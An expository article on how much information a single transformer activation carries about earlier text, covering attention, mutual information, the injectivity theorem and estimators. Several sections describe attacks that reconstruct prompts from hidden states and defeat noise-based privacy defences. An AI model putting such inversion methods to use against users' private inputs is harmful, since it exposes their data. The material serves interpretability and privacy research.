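# Measuring How Much Information a Single Activation Position Carries

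## What a position holds and what it would mean to summarize

A transformer language model, the type of neural network behind current chatbots, splits a sentence such as "Maria sold the old boat." into short pieces and keeps a separate vector of numbers for each piece at every layer. Researchers who study the inside of these networks often say that some of those vectors "summarize" the text before them. They usually mean the vectors for commas, periods and line breaks, which mean little by themselves and so seem like convenient places to store other information. Whether they are right depends on how much information about the earlier text one such vector carries and on how the rest of the network uses it. Methods for measuring this range from information theory to experiments that overwrite a vector and record how the output changes. These methods don't all measure the same thing, so they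 can produce different results for the same comma.

### One period, layer by layer

The pieces are called tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. If each word is one token, the example's five words and period make six tokens. A token's position is its place in the input, so the period is at position six. A position's prefix is all the text up to and including the token at that position.

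The model starts by looking up each token's embedding, a vector in a table that it learned in training. At this stage the period in the example has the same embedding as any other period, perhaps with a code for its place in the sequence, and it holds nothing about Maria or the boat.

The token's vector then passes through the model's layers. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at a position as a residual stream. Every block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the vector at one position after one layer.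 "The period's activation" therefore refers to a series of vectors, one per layer, and a claim about it can be true at layer 10 and false at layer 30.

The feed-forward block works on each position separately, in the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) laid out in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. It can rework what the period's stream already contains, but it cannot fetch anything from "sold". Only attention does that. An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. At the receiving position i, a head computes a query from the stream, q_i = W_Q x_i. At every position j that it may draw on, it computes a key, k_j = W_K x_j, and a value, v_j = W_V x_j. The match between query and key sets a weight:

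A_ij = softmax_j (q_i · k_j / √d_k)

Here d_k is the dimension of the key vector, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then adds W_O Σ_j A_ij v_j to the stream at position i. The queries and keys determine which positions the content comes from, and the values determine the content itself.

A causal mask restricts the choice of j. Before the softmax, the model sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The period can receive information from the five words and from itself, but not from the next sentence.

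In the first layer, the other five streams still hold information only about their own tokens, so the period receives information about separate words, such as "sold" and "boat", which the feed-forward block can combine. By the second layer, the other streams have also received information from one another. The stream at "boat" may now hold information about "old" and "sold" as well, and a head that reads from "boat" can copy all of it to the period. Elhage and colleagues avoid calling these deeper vectors "embeddings" because they think much of the information in a stream is often used for tokens other than its own. Whatever a block has added stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it.

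Suppose the text continues as "Maria sold the old boat. Her brother was furious about the". A good guess for the next word is "sale", which requires information about the verb. At the final "the", an attention head can take that information directly from "sold", whose keys and values are still available at every layer. If an earlier layer moved the information to the period, a head can take it from there instead, or from both positions. The architecture favors neither route. In earlier recurrent networks, each hidden state is a function of the previous state and the current input, so anything the network retains of the first sentence has to be summarized in the state at the period. A transformer can attend to the earlier positions directly, so whether it also summarizes the sentence at the period has to be measured.

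The architecture prevents later positions from reading what the period gains in the final layer, because attention heads read the residual streams as they stand at the start of each layer. That information can affect only the prediction of the next token.

### Entropy and mutual information

Take a set of test texts in which half read "Maria sold the old boat." and half read "Maria bought the old boat." Call the verb X. The uncertainty about X before anyone looks at the model is its entropy:

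H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For two equally likely verbs this comes to exactly 1 bit. If nine texts in ten had "sold", it would be about 0.47 bits, because a blind guess would already be right most of the time. The mutual information between the verb and the period's activation A is the average amount by which knowing A reduces that uncertainty:

I(X; A) = H(X) − H(X | A)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. Before the first layer, the period's vector is the same in both versions of the sentence, so the mutual information is 0 bits. Once a head has copied the verb to the period's position without loss, the mutual information is 1 bit, its maximum here.

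Claude Shannon defined these quantities in 1948, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, for a noisy channel in which X is the symbol sent and A the symbol received. In one of his examples, a channel for two equally likely symbols gets one in 100 wrong. It loses 0.081 bits per symbol rather than 0.01, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. By the same calculation, if someone guesses the verb from the period's activation and is right 99 times in 100, with errors equally common in both directions, the guesses carry 0.919 bits and the activation carries at least that much. Coin-flip guesses carry no information even though they are right half the time, so accuracy and information are different scales.

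The figure also depends on the test texts as much as on the model. If nine out of ten texts used "sold", an activation could carry at most 0.47 bits about the verb, even if it encoded the verb perfectly.

### Four meanings of "how much information"

Someone who asks how much information the period carries may want to know whether its activation identifies the earlier text in principle, whether a given reader can decode that text from it, whether attention moved the text's content to that position, or whether the model uses that content there. These questions can easily have different answers.

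Identification is the easiest of them to satisfy. A model computes the period's activation from the prefix alone, so the same prefix always gives the same vector. If different prefixes also always gave different vectors, the activation would determine the prefix completely, and the mutual information would equal the entropy of the prefix, its maximum. But the same would be true at "boat" and at "old", each for its own prefix, and vectors that differed only in the sixth decimal place would count as fully distinct. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, call this property encoding and define it as mutual information above some threshold. The definition doesn't include a reader, so the mutual information can be high even if neither a researcher nor a later layer could extract anything from the activation.

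How much information can be decoded from an activation depends on the reader, which may be a probe (a small model that learns to predict a chosen property from an activation) or a second language model. Under Su and Zhang's definition, a family of readers decodes a variable if some member gets the expected error below a chosen tolerance. A result therefore applies to a particular combination of activation, family of readers and tolerance. Their proof that encoding does not guarantee decodability uses a number M, equally likely to be negative or positive, and a representation that stores only M². No reader can recover M because its sign is lost, although the representation still carries information about its size. In a more ordinary example from *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), the signals that leave the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but a linear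 reader can pick it out only after further processing.

A probe can also give the right answer when the activation doesn't hold it. If the test texts pair "boat" with "sold" and "car" with "bought", the probe can infer the verb from an activation that holds only the noun.

Inflow is the information attention has moved into a position from earlier ones. It describes an activation's history rather than its present content. Attention weights record it only loosely. A large weight on a value vector close to zero moves almost nothing. Information about the verb "sold" may reach the period through "boat", in which case the period's weight on "sold" doesn't reflect it. A later layer may also erase what an earlier one brought in.

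Information at a position is used if altering it there changes the model's later output. Su and Zhang separate use from decodability with another small construction, a vector with two independent parts, M and Z, and an output that depends only on the sign of Z. A probe reads M perfectly, but M has no effect on the output. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw the same distinction between the information that one could decode from a representation and the information that later stages do decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) separates two questions about single tokens, "what information is present?" and "what information is used?" Information can also be used when a linear probe can't decode it, because the model's later layers may extract something that the probe misses.

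Whether a model uses information also depends on the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's 2023 criterion, under which an activation represents a property only if the system uses information about that property to perform a particular task. For example, a model may use information about the verb carried at the period to predict "sale", but not use it when the next sentence is about the weather.

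Baker and colleagues compare how philosophy, neuroscience and computer science discuss representation, and they arrive at a similar list. In their account, an internal state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, its format may be usable, and the system may actually use it. Their list has no counterpart to inflow, which needs a separate entry for transformers because each token has its own stream and content has to move between streams.

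### What a summary position has to do

A summary position holds a condensed form of earlier text, which later computation uses instead of the text itself. This definition has four conditions, and each can fail while the other three hold.

To count as a summary, an activation must carry information about the earlier text beyond what the token itself reveals. An activation at "boat" that reveals a boat is not evidence of summarizing. The right measure is conditional mutual information, which is how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the earlier text, on average, for someone who already knows the token and its position. Periods are convenient because the token is always the same, so if position is also held constant, any difference between two periods' activations must come from the text before them. If position varies, position itself reveals something about that text, since a period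 at position 40 must follow a long prefix.

A position that summarizes must hold more information about earlier tokens than comparable positions do. Attention brings earlier material to every token, so finding the verb at the period is little evidence of a summary if "boat" and "Her" hold it equally well. Which positions are comparable is partly a matter of judgment. A period at the end of a paragraph tends to hold more than a noun at the start because it has a longer prefix to draw on, regardless of any effect of punctuation. A neighboring token with almost the same prefix is a fairer comparison.

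Later computation has to read the content at the period and not from the source words. This is a claim about mediation, in the sense of Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey that organizes interpretability research around the intermediate steps between a cause and its effect. To measure the indirect effect through a mediator z, one runs the model on an input x, records some measure m of the output, and repeats the run with z set to a different value:

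IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

In the example, z is the period's activation, z₂ could be its value from the "bought" version, and m could be the model's score for "sale" minus its score for "purchase". If the period summarizes the sentence, swapping its activation should change m a lot, and swapping the activations at "sold" while keeping the period's original activation should change m little. If both swaps change m substantially, the period is one of several routes by which the information reaches the output.

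Even a large effect does not establish what an activation stores. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance, meaning that changing a component affects the behavior, from causal role, meaning what the component does. Because a period also marks the end of a sentence, erasing its activation might disrupt the model's output by removing that marker, even if no stored content is lost. A swap that changes "sale" to "purchase" and leaves the grammar intact is much better evidence that the period carried the verb.

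Finally, the content has to cover the passage in condensed form. Baker and colleagues explain two machine learning terms that help make this precise. A representation is sufficient for a task if it contains as much information relevant to the task as the input does, and minimal if it contains nothing else. A word-for-word copy of "Maria sold the old boat." would be sufficient for almost any task, but it condenses nothing. Recording only that a sale took place is condensed enough but leaves out who sold what. A summary should support answers to several questions about the event, and should come out much the same for "Maria found a buyer for her old boat." The definition doesn't specify how many questions or how similar the summaries must be, so researchers have to choose, and two who choose differently can disagree about the same activation without either having made a mistake.

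### The weak claim and the strong claim

Saying that a position "summarizes" earlier text can be a weak claim or a much stronger one. The weak claim is that the position stores one named variable from the text, such as the verb in the example or whether a clause was positive or negative. This claim has to meet the first three demands, and only for that variable. The strong claim is that the position stores the gist of the passage, and it has to meet all four.

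*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) uses "summarization" to mean that a model gathers causally important information about an entity at one token and later uses it from there, instead of attending back to the words it came from. This definition requires the information to be routed through that token, but a single variable is enough to satisfy it, so it amounts to the weak claim. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the strong claim. It treats punctuation as a form of context memory because a trained decoder can reconstruct the prefix from a single token, though this doesn't show that the model itself uses the information.

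Evidence for the weak claim is not enough to establish the strong one. The activation at a period can encode sentiment perfectly and still contain nothing about Maria, and a researcher who tests for one property at a time will learn only about the properties tested.

There is also a general reason to doubt the strong claim. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) argues that training on next-token prediction does not guarantee information-rich vectors, because the model can access the entire input and usually needs only a few earlier tokens to predict the next one. If the model can still look up "sold", storing a second copy at the period does little to improve its predictions.

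Training does push somewhat the other way. The prediction error at a later token depends partly on what the model computed at earlier positions, so training adjusts those computations to reduce it. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways that content useful for later tokens could end up at a position. In pre-caching, the model computes something there that does not help predict the next token but will help later. In the breadcrumbs account, the features that best predict the next token happen to be useful at later positions too.

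The breadcrumbs account is somewhat plausible for periods. The range of likely next words is fairly narrow after "the old", but almost anything can follow a period, and a good prediction may depend on what the whole passage was about. A period's activation could then hold much of the passage's gist because it helps the model predict the start of the next sentence, whether or not any later token uses it.

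## What theory says one activation can hold

A period's activation has a fixed number of entries, and a computer stores each entry in a fixed number of bits, which puts a hard limit on how much text the activation can hold. In one small model of the Llama 3 family, the activation has 2,048 entries, which makes 32,768 bits at 16 bits each. Picking out one token from the model's vocabulary of 128,256 takes log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits, so a single activation can store at most about 1,931 arbitrary tokens.

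Ordinary text needs fewer bits per token than arbitrary tokens because it is more predictable. If a good compression scheme needed 4 bits per token, the same activation could hold about 8,000 tokens. Researchers have reached part of this theoretical capacity by optimizing a vector directly to hold a passage, but a model produces ordinary activations in the course of predicting text, and nothing requires them to use their full capacity.

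*The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (Zhou, 2026) uses this kind of count to bound how many facts a model with a fixed-size memory can recall from a long input. The bound doesn't apply to a transformer as a whole, because it keeps vectors for every past position and its memory grows with the text, but a single activation has a fixed size. Allowing a 1 percent error rate per token raises the ceiling only from 1,931 tokens to about 1,960. By Fano's inequality, a reader that gets each token right with probability 1 − ε must still extract at least (1 − ε) log₂ V − h(ε) bits per token, where V is the vocabulary size and h(ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε.

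A second general result, the data processing inequality, limits what a reader can get out of an activation. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

A probe might guess the verb in "Maria sold the old boat." from the activation at the period. The guess can't carry more information about the verb than the activation does, so the probe's score sets a lower bound on how much of that information the activation holds.

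Across layers, the data processing inequality applies to all positions taken together. The full set of vectors at layer 11 is a function of the full set at layer 10, so once a layer has lost a variable from every position, no later layer can recover it. The inequality does not apply to a single position across layers, because attention brings in content from other positions. The period's activation at layer 11, for example, depends on more than its own activation at layer 10, so the information at one position can grow with depth.

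### The injectivity theorem

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, in exact arithmetic, a transformer almost always gives different prompts different activations at the last position. A function is injective if it never maps two inputs to the same output. The result holds even though attention averages vectors and layer normalization, which rescales a vector before each block, discards the vector's original length. The theorem also covers positions in the middle of a text, because the causal mask keeps later tokens from affecting earlier activations. The activation at a comma, for example, is the same as if the text ended there.

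The proof takes two different prompts, s and s′, and treats the model's parameters θ as the variable. With r(s; θ) for the final activation at the last position, the squared distance between the two activations is

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

and a collision is a θ for which h(θ) = 0. The model's blocks consist of polynomials, exponentials, ratios with nonzero denominators and similar functions. This makes h real-analytic, meaning that near any point a convergent power series reproduces it exactly. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, in the way that a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.

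A single θ with h(θ) > 0 therefore rules out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by hand. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, they switch off the blocks, so the final activation is just the token's embedding plus a code for its position, and they choose embeddings and codes that make this sum different for the two prompts. If the prompts differ only earlier, they set one attention head to attend almost entirely to the first mismatch and copy the token from that position. Since the vocabulary and context length are finite, there are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the union of their collision sets also has measure zero. Random initialization from a Gaussian, or any other distribution with a density, lands in that union with probability zero.

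The probability of a collision remains zero after any finite number of training steps. A step of gradient descent moves θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η is the step size, which the proof takes to be between 0 and 1. This map is locally invertible outside a set of measure zero, so it can't turn a region of parameter space that has volume into one that has none. The parameters therefore still have a distribution with a density after each step, which keeps the probability of a collision at zero. The same holds when each step uses only a small batch of the training data.

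The theorem assumes smooth activation functions in the feed-forward blocks, which all 18 models that the paper surveys have. It also assumes that nobody has deliberately set the parameters to break injectivity, for example by giving two vocabulary items the same embedding. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) points out that the proof does not cover training runs that clip gradients or update parameters in low precision, both of which are common. The evidence for injectivity in the models people use is therefore mostly empirical.

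### Looking for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code through six models and compared the activations at the last position, which took about 5 billion comparisons. They found no pair closer than their collision threshold of 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. For two small models, they also took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. The closest pairs they inspected were nearly identical pieces of Python code, one of which had a few extra line breaks at the end.

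Another test in the same paper is more directly relevant to summarizing. It used 10,000 different 50-token passages from Wikipedia, each followed by the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is always "dog", but the activations at "lazy" still differed by at least 6.2 in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. An activation can therefore keep a trace of earlier text that is irrelevant to the next word.

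The distances grow from layer to layer, and the paper takes this to mean that deeper layers separate prompts more sharply. Von Strauss found that most of the growth comes from the vectors getting longer. Relative to the average vector length in each layer, the distances stay roughly the same through the network.

Even the model's output may identify the prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that the full list of next-token probabilities is almost surely different for every prompt.

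### Reading the text back

SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, uses injectivity to recover an unknown prompt. It needs a copy of the model and the prompt's activations at every position in one layer, and it works from left to right:

1. At position 1, it runs the model on candidate tokens one at a time and compares each resulting activation with the observed one. The candidate that matches is the first token.
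2. At position 2, it puts the recovered first token in front of each candidate and looks for a match again.
3. It continues in this way, always with the whole recovered prefix in place, until it reaches the last position.

SIPIT needs at most T times the vocabulary size in trials to recover a prompt of T tokens, and usually far fewer, because it uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On GPT-2 Small it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. SIPIT also tolerates errors in the observed activations, as long as they are smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

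SIPIT's success is weak evidence about how much one activation holds. At each step the algorithm already knows the prefix, so the activation only has to identify the next token. For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that takes less than 16 bits. Someone with only the last activation would have to search over whole prompts. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, whereas SIPIT needs at most about a million trials to recover one. Nikolaou and colleagues note that recovery from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but leave an efficient method to future work. Later authors sometimes miss this difference. For example, *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) describes SIPIT as if it needed only the last activation.

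*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes a method that also needs the activations at all positions. It replaces the unknown token with a vector that can take any value, adjusts that vector by gradient descent until the model reproduces the observed activation, and then looks for a nearby token that fits. In GPT-2, the method recovered 66.9 percent of 10-token prompts exactly. With twice as many steps and 10,000 candidates per position instead of 2,000, it recovered 97.5 percent. Most failures were on common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbors. SIPIT recovered every prompt in the same comparison and was at least 27 times faster.

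When a recovered token was wrong, the recomputed activations stopped matching the observed ones from that position on, and by the end of the prompt the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct recovery. Even a wrong function word can leave a measurable difference in the activations that follow it, at least for someone who knows the rest of the text and can compare activations to many decimal places.

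### Where finite precision breaks the guarantee

The theorem treats activations as real numbers with unlimited digits, but an activation with 2,048 entries of 16 bits can take at most 2³²⁷⁶⁸ different values. There are 128,256ⁿ possible prompts of n tokens. From n = 1,932 on, there are more prompts than activations, so at least two prompts must share one. Models of this kind accept much longer inputs, so they can't be exactly injective over all possible inputs. But nearly all of those prompts are random strings of tokens, and the count doesn't show that any two sensible texts share an activation.

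Repetitive text can come close to colliding much sooner. In *Transformers need glasses!* (2024), Barbero, Banino and colleagues compared a sequence with a copy in which the last token appears once more. They proved that the two final activations get arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, if the influence of the position codes fades with distance. This happens because attention takes a weighted average, and one more copy of a token barely changes an average over many. In Gemma 7B, about 50 repeated digits brought the difference near the limit of the number format's precision. Varied digits delayed the effect, and a comma after every third digit kept the activations apart. The commas helped by breaking up the repetition, so this isn't evidence that they summarized the digits. These results don't contradict the theorem, because two activations can be extremely close without being equal.

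Von Strauss shows that rounding keeps a set of activations distinct if it moves each one by less than m/2, where the margin m is the smallest distance between any two of them. Rounding each of d entries to a grid with step δ moves a vector by at most √d · δ/2, so any step smaller than m/√d is safe. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts, rounding the activations to 8 bits caused no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits caused 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. The 4-bit grid was crude, using one step size per layer based on the layer's largest entry.

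Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in 4-bit models, but they rounded the weights. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model, whose activations still have many more than 4 bits per entry. It is therefore reasonable to assume that an activation determines its prefix for natural text of moderate length at ordinary precision.

### Why exact mutual information cannot rank positions

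This assumption has an awkward consequence for anyone looking for summary positions. Let P_t be the prefix up to position t and A_t the activation there. If A_t determines P_t, their mutual information is at its maximum, the entropy of the prefix:

I(P_t; A_t) = H(P_t)

This entropy doesn't depend on the model at all. Adding a token X_{t+1} can't lower it:

H(P_{t+1}) = H(P_t) + H(X_{t+1} | P_t) ≥ H(P_t)

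Every position therefore carries at least as much information about its prefix as any earlier position does about its own, no matter which tokens are there. A period scores higher than the words before it only because it comes later, and the first word of the next sentence scores at least as high as the period.

For a particular piece of earlier text, the scores are exactly equal. Suppose a clause C is followed by a comma and then a noun. C is part of the prefix at both the comma and the noun, so both activations determine C, and each has mutual information H(C) with it. In the test texts where Maria either "sold" or "bought" the boat, every position from the verb onward carries exactly 1 bit about the verb, including "the", the period and the last word of the following paragraph.

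It doesn't help to condition on the token, which is the usual way to discount what the token itself reveals. The conditional version is

I(P_t; A_t | X_t) = H(P_t | X_t)

or how much uncertainty about the prefix remains for someone who knows its last token. This may well be larger for a comma than for a noun, since a noun gives away more about what came before it. But that is a fact about English. The theorem holds at random initialization too, so an untrained network would give the comma and the noun the same scores as a trained one.

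Researchers ran into the same problem in an earlier debate about how neural networks learn. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) reported that hidden layers lose information about their input during a later stage of training, called the compression phase. *Estimating Differential Entropy under Gaussian Convolutions* (2018) objected that in a network without randomness, the mutual information between the input and a hidden layer can't change, because it is constant for discrete inputs and infinite for continuous ones. The reported changes came from sorting the activations into bins before measuring. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) agrees that the exact quantity is uninformative, but treats the compression in the binned estimates as meaningful. Coarse bins group nearby activations together, so a binned estimate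 reflects how tightly the activations cluster, which exact mutual information doesn't measure.

### Adding noise or limiting the reader

Adding noise makes the measured information depend on the distance between activations. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adds a little Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden neuron and measures the mutual information of the noisy network. With a trained language model, a researcher can instead add noise only when measuring.

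Suppose changing "sold" to "bought" moves the activation at the period by 4 units and the activation at the next word by 0.1 units. Without noise, both positions carry 1 bit about the verb. After adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the best possible reader guesses the verb correctly 97.7 percent of the time at the period and 52 percent of the time at the next word. These guesses carry about 0.84 bits and 0.001 bits, respectively.

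The size of that difference depends on the noise, which the researcher chooses. If one position has longer vectors than another, noise of a fixed size will make it appear to hold more information, even though layer normalization removes the difference in length before the next block processes the vector. Scaling the noise to the typical length at each position avoids this, but the researcher must still decide which directions should get more noise.

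Bell shows that how much an attacker can learn from a noisy activation depends on the directions of the noise and on what the attacker knows about it. The study tests whether noise can hide a prompt from an attacker who sees one activation from its last position and has to pick the right prefix from a list. In Mistral-7B, with a list of 500, the attacker was right 93 to 95 percent of the time under simple kinds of noise, even when the noise was strong enough to distort the model's predictions badly. Concentrating the noise on directions that separate prefixes well cut this to 7 percent while distorting the predictions by a similar amount. But an attacker who knew the shape of the noise could discount those directions and was right every time.

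Bell then tried 1,536 noise settings across five models, with a list of 50,000 prefixes. No setting preserved the model's top prediction at least half the time while also keeping the best attacker from identifying the prefix more than half the time. But picking one prefix from 50,000 takes only 15.6 bits, about as much as naming a single GPT-2 token. Specifying 32 arbitrary tokens would take about 500 bits, so successful retrieval does not prove that the whole prefix survives the noise.

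The information that identifies a prefix may also lie outside the directions that matter for prediction. A small shift δ in an activation changes the next-token distribution by about ½ δᵀFδ nats, where the Fisher information matrix F measures how sensitive the prediction is to each direction. Whether a reader can tell two prefixes apart depends on the distance between their activations, which can be far apart in directions that matter little for prediction. Bell estimated the 128 directions that matter most for prediction and found that they accounted for about as much of the distance between prefixes as any 128 directions would. In Mistral-7B, removing these directions changed the next-token distribution by 0.065 nats, while keeping only these directions changed it by 5.29 nats.

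Removing the supposedly most sensitive directions did surprisingly little, and a check in the same study suggests why. For the three largest models, Bell estimated these directions from only 200 prefixes. When Bell repeated the estimate on two separate sets of 200, the directions from one set accounted for just 5 to 7 percent of the sensitivity in the other. The directions therefore depended largely on which prefixes were sampled, and removing 128 mostly arbitrary directions out of 4,096 should do little harm. In GPT-2 Small, where Bell used 2,000 prefixes, removing the estimated directions did more damage than removing all the others. The mathematics shows that identifying a prefix and predicting the next token can rely on different directions, but these measurements don't establish which directions the large models use for each.

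In theory, the last activation determines the prefix just as fully as the activations at all positions do, but a limited decoder can also recover much less from it. Bell trained a decoder with 57 million parameters to write out a prefix from GPT-2's activation at its last position. It got 7.8 percent of the tokens right and reproduced no complete prefix. A similar decoder that received the activations at all 32 positions reproduced 94 percent of the prefixes exactly. A better decoder might recover more from the single activation, so 7.8 percent is a lower bound on the share of tokens that can be recovered from it.

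Measures of usable information count only what a chosen family of probes can extract. The data processing inequality does not hold for these measures, because a layer can make information easier to extract without adding any. For example, a linear probe may recover the clause from the activation at the comma but not from the one at the noun that follows, even though both activations determine the clause completely.

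## Estimating mutual information from samples

Calculating mutual information exactly requires the probability of every possible text, which nobody knows. A researcher instead runs the model on N texts, records the activation at one position in each, such as the period after the first sentence, and estimates the mutual information from those N pairs of text and activation. Every estimator blurs the activations, for example by sorting them into bins. This blurring allows estimates to differ between positions even though the exact quantity can't, but it also makes the result depend partly on the method.

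### Counting bins and codes

The simplest estimator gives each activation a label and counts how often each label occurs with each value of the variable. Suppose 500 texts contain "Maria sold the old boat." and 500 contain "Maria bought the old boat.", with varying text before the sentence, and a rule labels each of the 1,000 activations at the period A or B. If 450 "sold" texts and 50 "bought" texts get label A, someone who sees only the label can guess the verb correctly 90 percent of the time. The label reduces uncertainty about the verb from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, so it carries 0.531 bits of information.

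The data processing inequality implies that the label can't carry more information about the verb than the activation does, but the difference can be made as small as one likes by using fine enough bins. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) shows this for variables with well-behaved densities.

Fine bins need far more data than anyone has. Cutting each of an activation's 2,048 entries into two ranges makes 2²⁰⁴⁸ bins, so nearly every activation ends up alone in its bin. The verb then looks perfectly predictable from the bin, and the estimated mutual information is 1 bit even if the activations are pure noise. If the variable is the whole prefix, the estimate is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, which is the maximum for 1,000 different texts. Shuffling the texts and repeating the count reveals the problem, because the estimate doesn't change.

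Learned codes keep the number of labels manageable. In vector quantization, training picks K representative vectors, and each activation's label is the index of the nearest one. With K = 1,024, a label carries at most 10 bits. The training objective affects which information those bits carry. If training minimizes the average distance between activations and their representatives, the labels will reflect whatever makes activations differ most, which may be the current token rather than a verb four words back.

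A researcher can split the information in a label C according to how far back the text lies:

I(C; X_t, X_{t−1}, …) = I(C; X_t) + I(C; X_{t−1} | X_t) + I(C; X_{t−2} | X_{t−1}, X_t) + …

The first term is the information the label gives about the current token, and each later term adds one earlier token. At a summary position, the terms for distant tokens should be larger than at neighboring positions. But the samples quickly become too sparse to estimate these terms reliably, because a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows more than 16 billion pairs.

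The mutual information between the period's label and the label at a later position could also help to test whether the period's activation anticipates later text. But both labels depend on the same earlier words, so if "sold" affects both, they share information even when no attention head reads from the period.

### Distances and trained critics

Nearest-neighbor estimators use distances instead of bins. For each text, they find the distance to its k-th closest neighbor, where a neighbor has to be close in both the variable and the activation. They then count how many texts lie within that distance in the variable alone, n_x, and in the activation alone, n_a. If the two are unrelated, many texts will be close in one but not in the other, so the counts are high. The standard formula is

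I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_a + 1)⟩

where the angle brackets mean an average over texts, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The method assumes that the probability density hardly changes between a point and its neighbors. In thousands of dimensions even the nearest neighbor is usually far away, so this assumption is doubtful. The formula also can't give much more than ln N nats, because neither count can fall below k − 1.

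Neural estimators train a network, called a critic, to tell real pairs of text and activation from mismatched ones. The best known is the Mutual Information Neural Estimator, or MINE, from 2018. Its critic f assigns a score to a text x and an activation a, and for any bounded critic

I(X; A) ≥ E_real[f(x, a)] − ln E_mismatched[e^f(x, a)]

Training adjusts the critic to make the right-hand side as large as possible. The inequality holds for true averages, but a researcher can compute only sample averages. Because of the exponential, a few rare mismatched pairs with very high scores can dominate the last term. If the sample misses them, the estimate is too high.

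InfoNCE, also from 2018, turns the problem into a multiple-choice test. The critic receives one activation and k candidate texts, and must pick the text that produced the activation. If its average loss is L, the estimate is ln k − L, which cannot exceed ln k. With 128 candidates, the maximum is 4.85 nats, or 7 bits.

McAllester and Stratos tested these estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors, for which a formula gives the true mutual information. Each estimator trained for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 pairs. All values are in nats:

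| True value | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

These are best cases, because McAllester and Stratos tuned every estimator to come as close as possible to the known answer. The last column is their own estimator, which trains one model to predict X without Y and another to predict X from Y, then subtracts the second model's loss from the first's. Measuring information by a probe's prediction loss rests on the same idea. Each loss overestimates an entropy, so the difference can be too high or too low. The estimator did well here partly because its models had the right Gaussian form, although a version with the wrong form was about as accurate. On real text, it estimated that two related news articles share about 120 bits and that randomly paired articles share −2.4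 bits, where the true value should be close to zero.

### What a million samples can guarantee

No estimator can guarantee a large value without assumptions about the data. McAllester and Stratos consider any procedure B that turns N samples into a number and that, whatever the distribution, stays at or below the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. They prove that for N ≥ 50, with probability at least 0.96,

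B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats

For a million samples, this is 2 × 13.82 + 5 ≈ 32.6 nats, or about 47 bits.

The proof uses the fact that mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the text. Suppose a researcher samples a million paragraphs and no two are the same. A source that picks uniformly from a fixed list of 148 trillion paragraphs has an entropy of only 47 bits, yet it would produce a sample with no repeats more than 99 percent of the time. The real source may have far more entropy, but the sample can't rule out the list, so a procedure that is safe for every distribution can't return more than 47 bits.

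MINE is subject to the limit because of its average of exponentials. If the critic gives every real pair in the sample a score of F and every mismatched pair a score of 0, the formula returns F, however large F is. But an event with probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of not occurring in N draws, so one in N mismatched pairs could also score F without any appearing in the sample. Including such pairs would add e^F/N to the average and lower the estimate to F − ln(e^F/N) = ln N.

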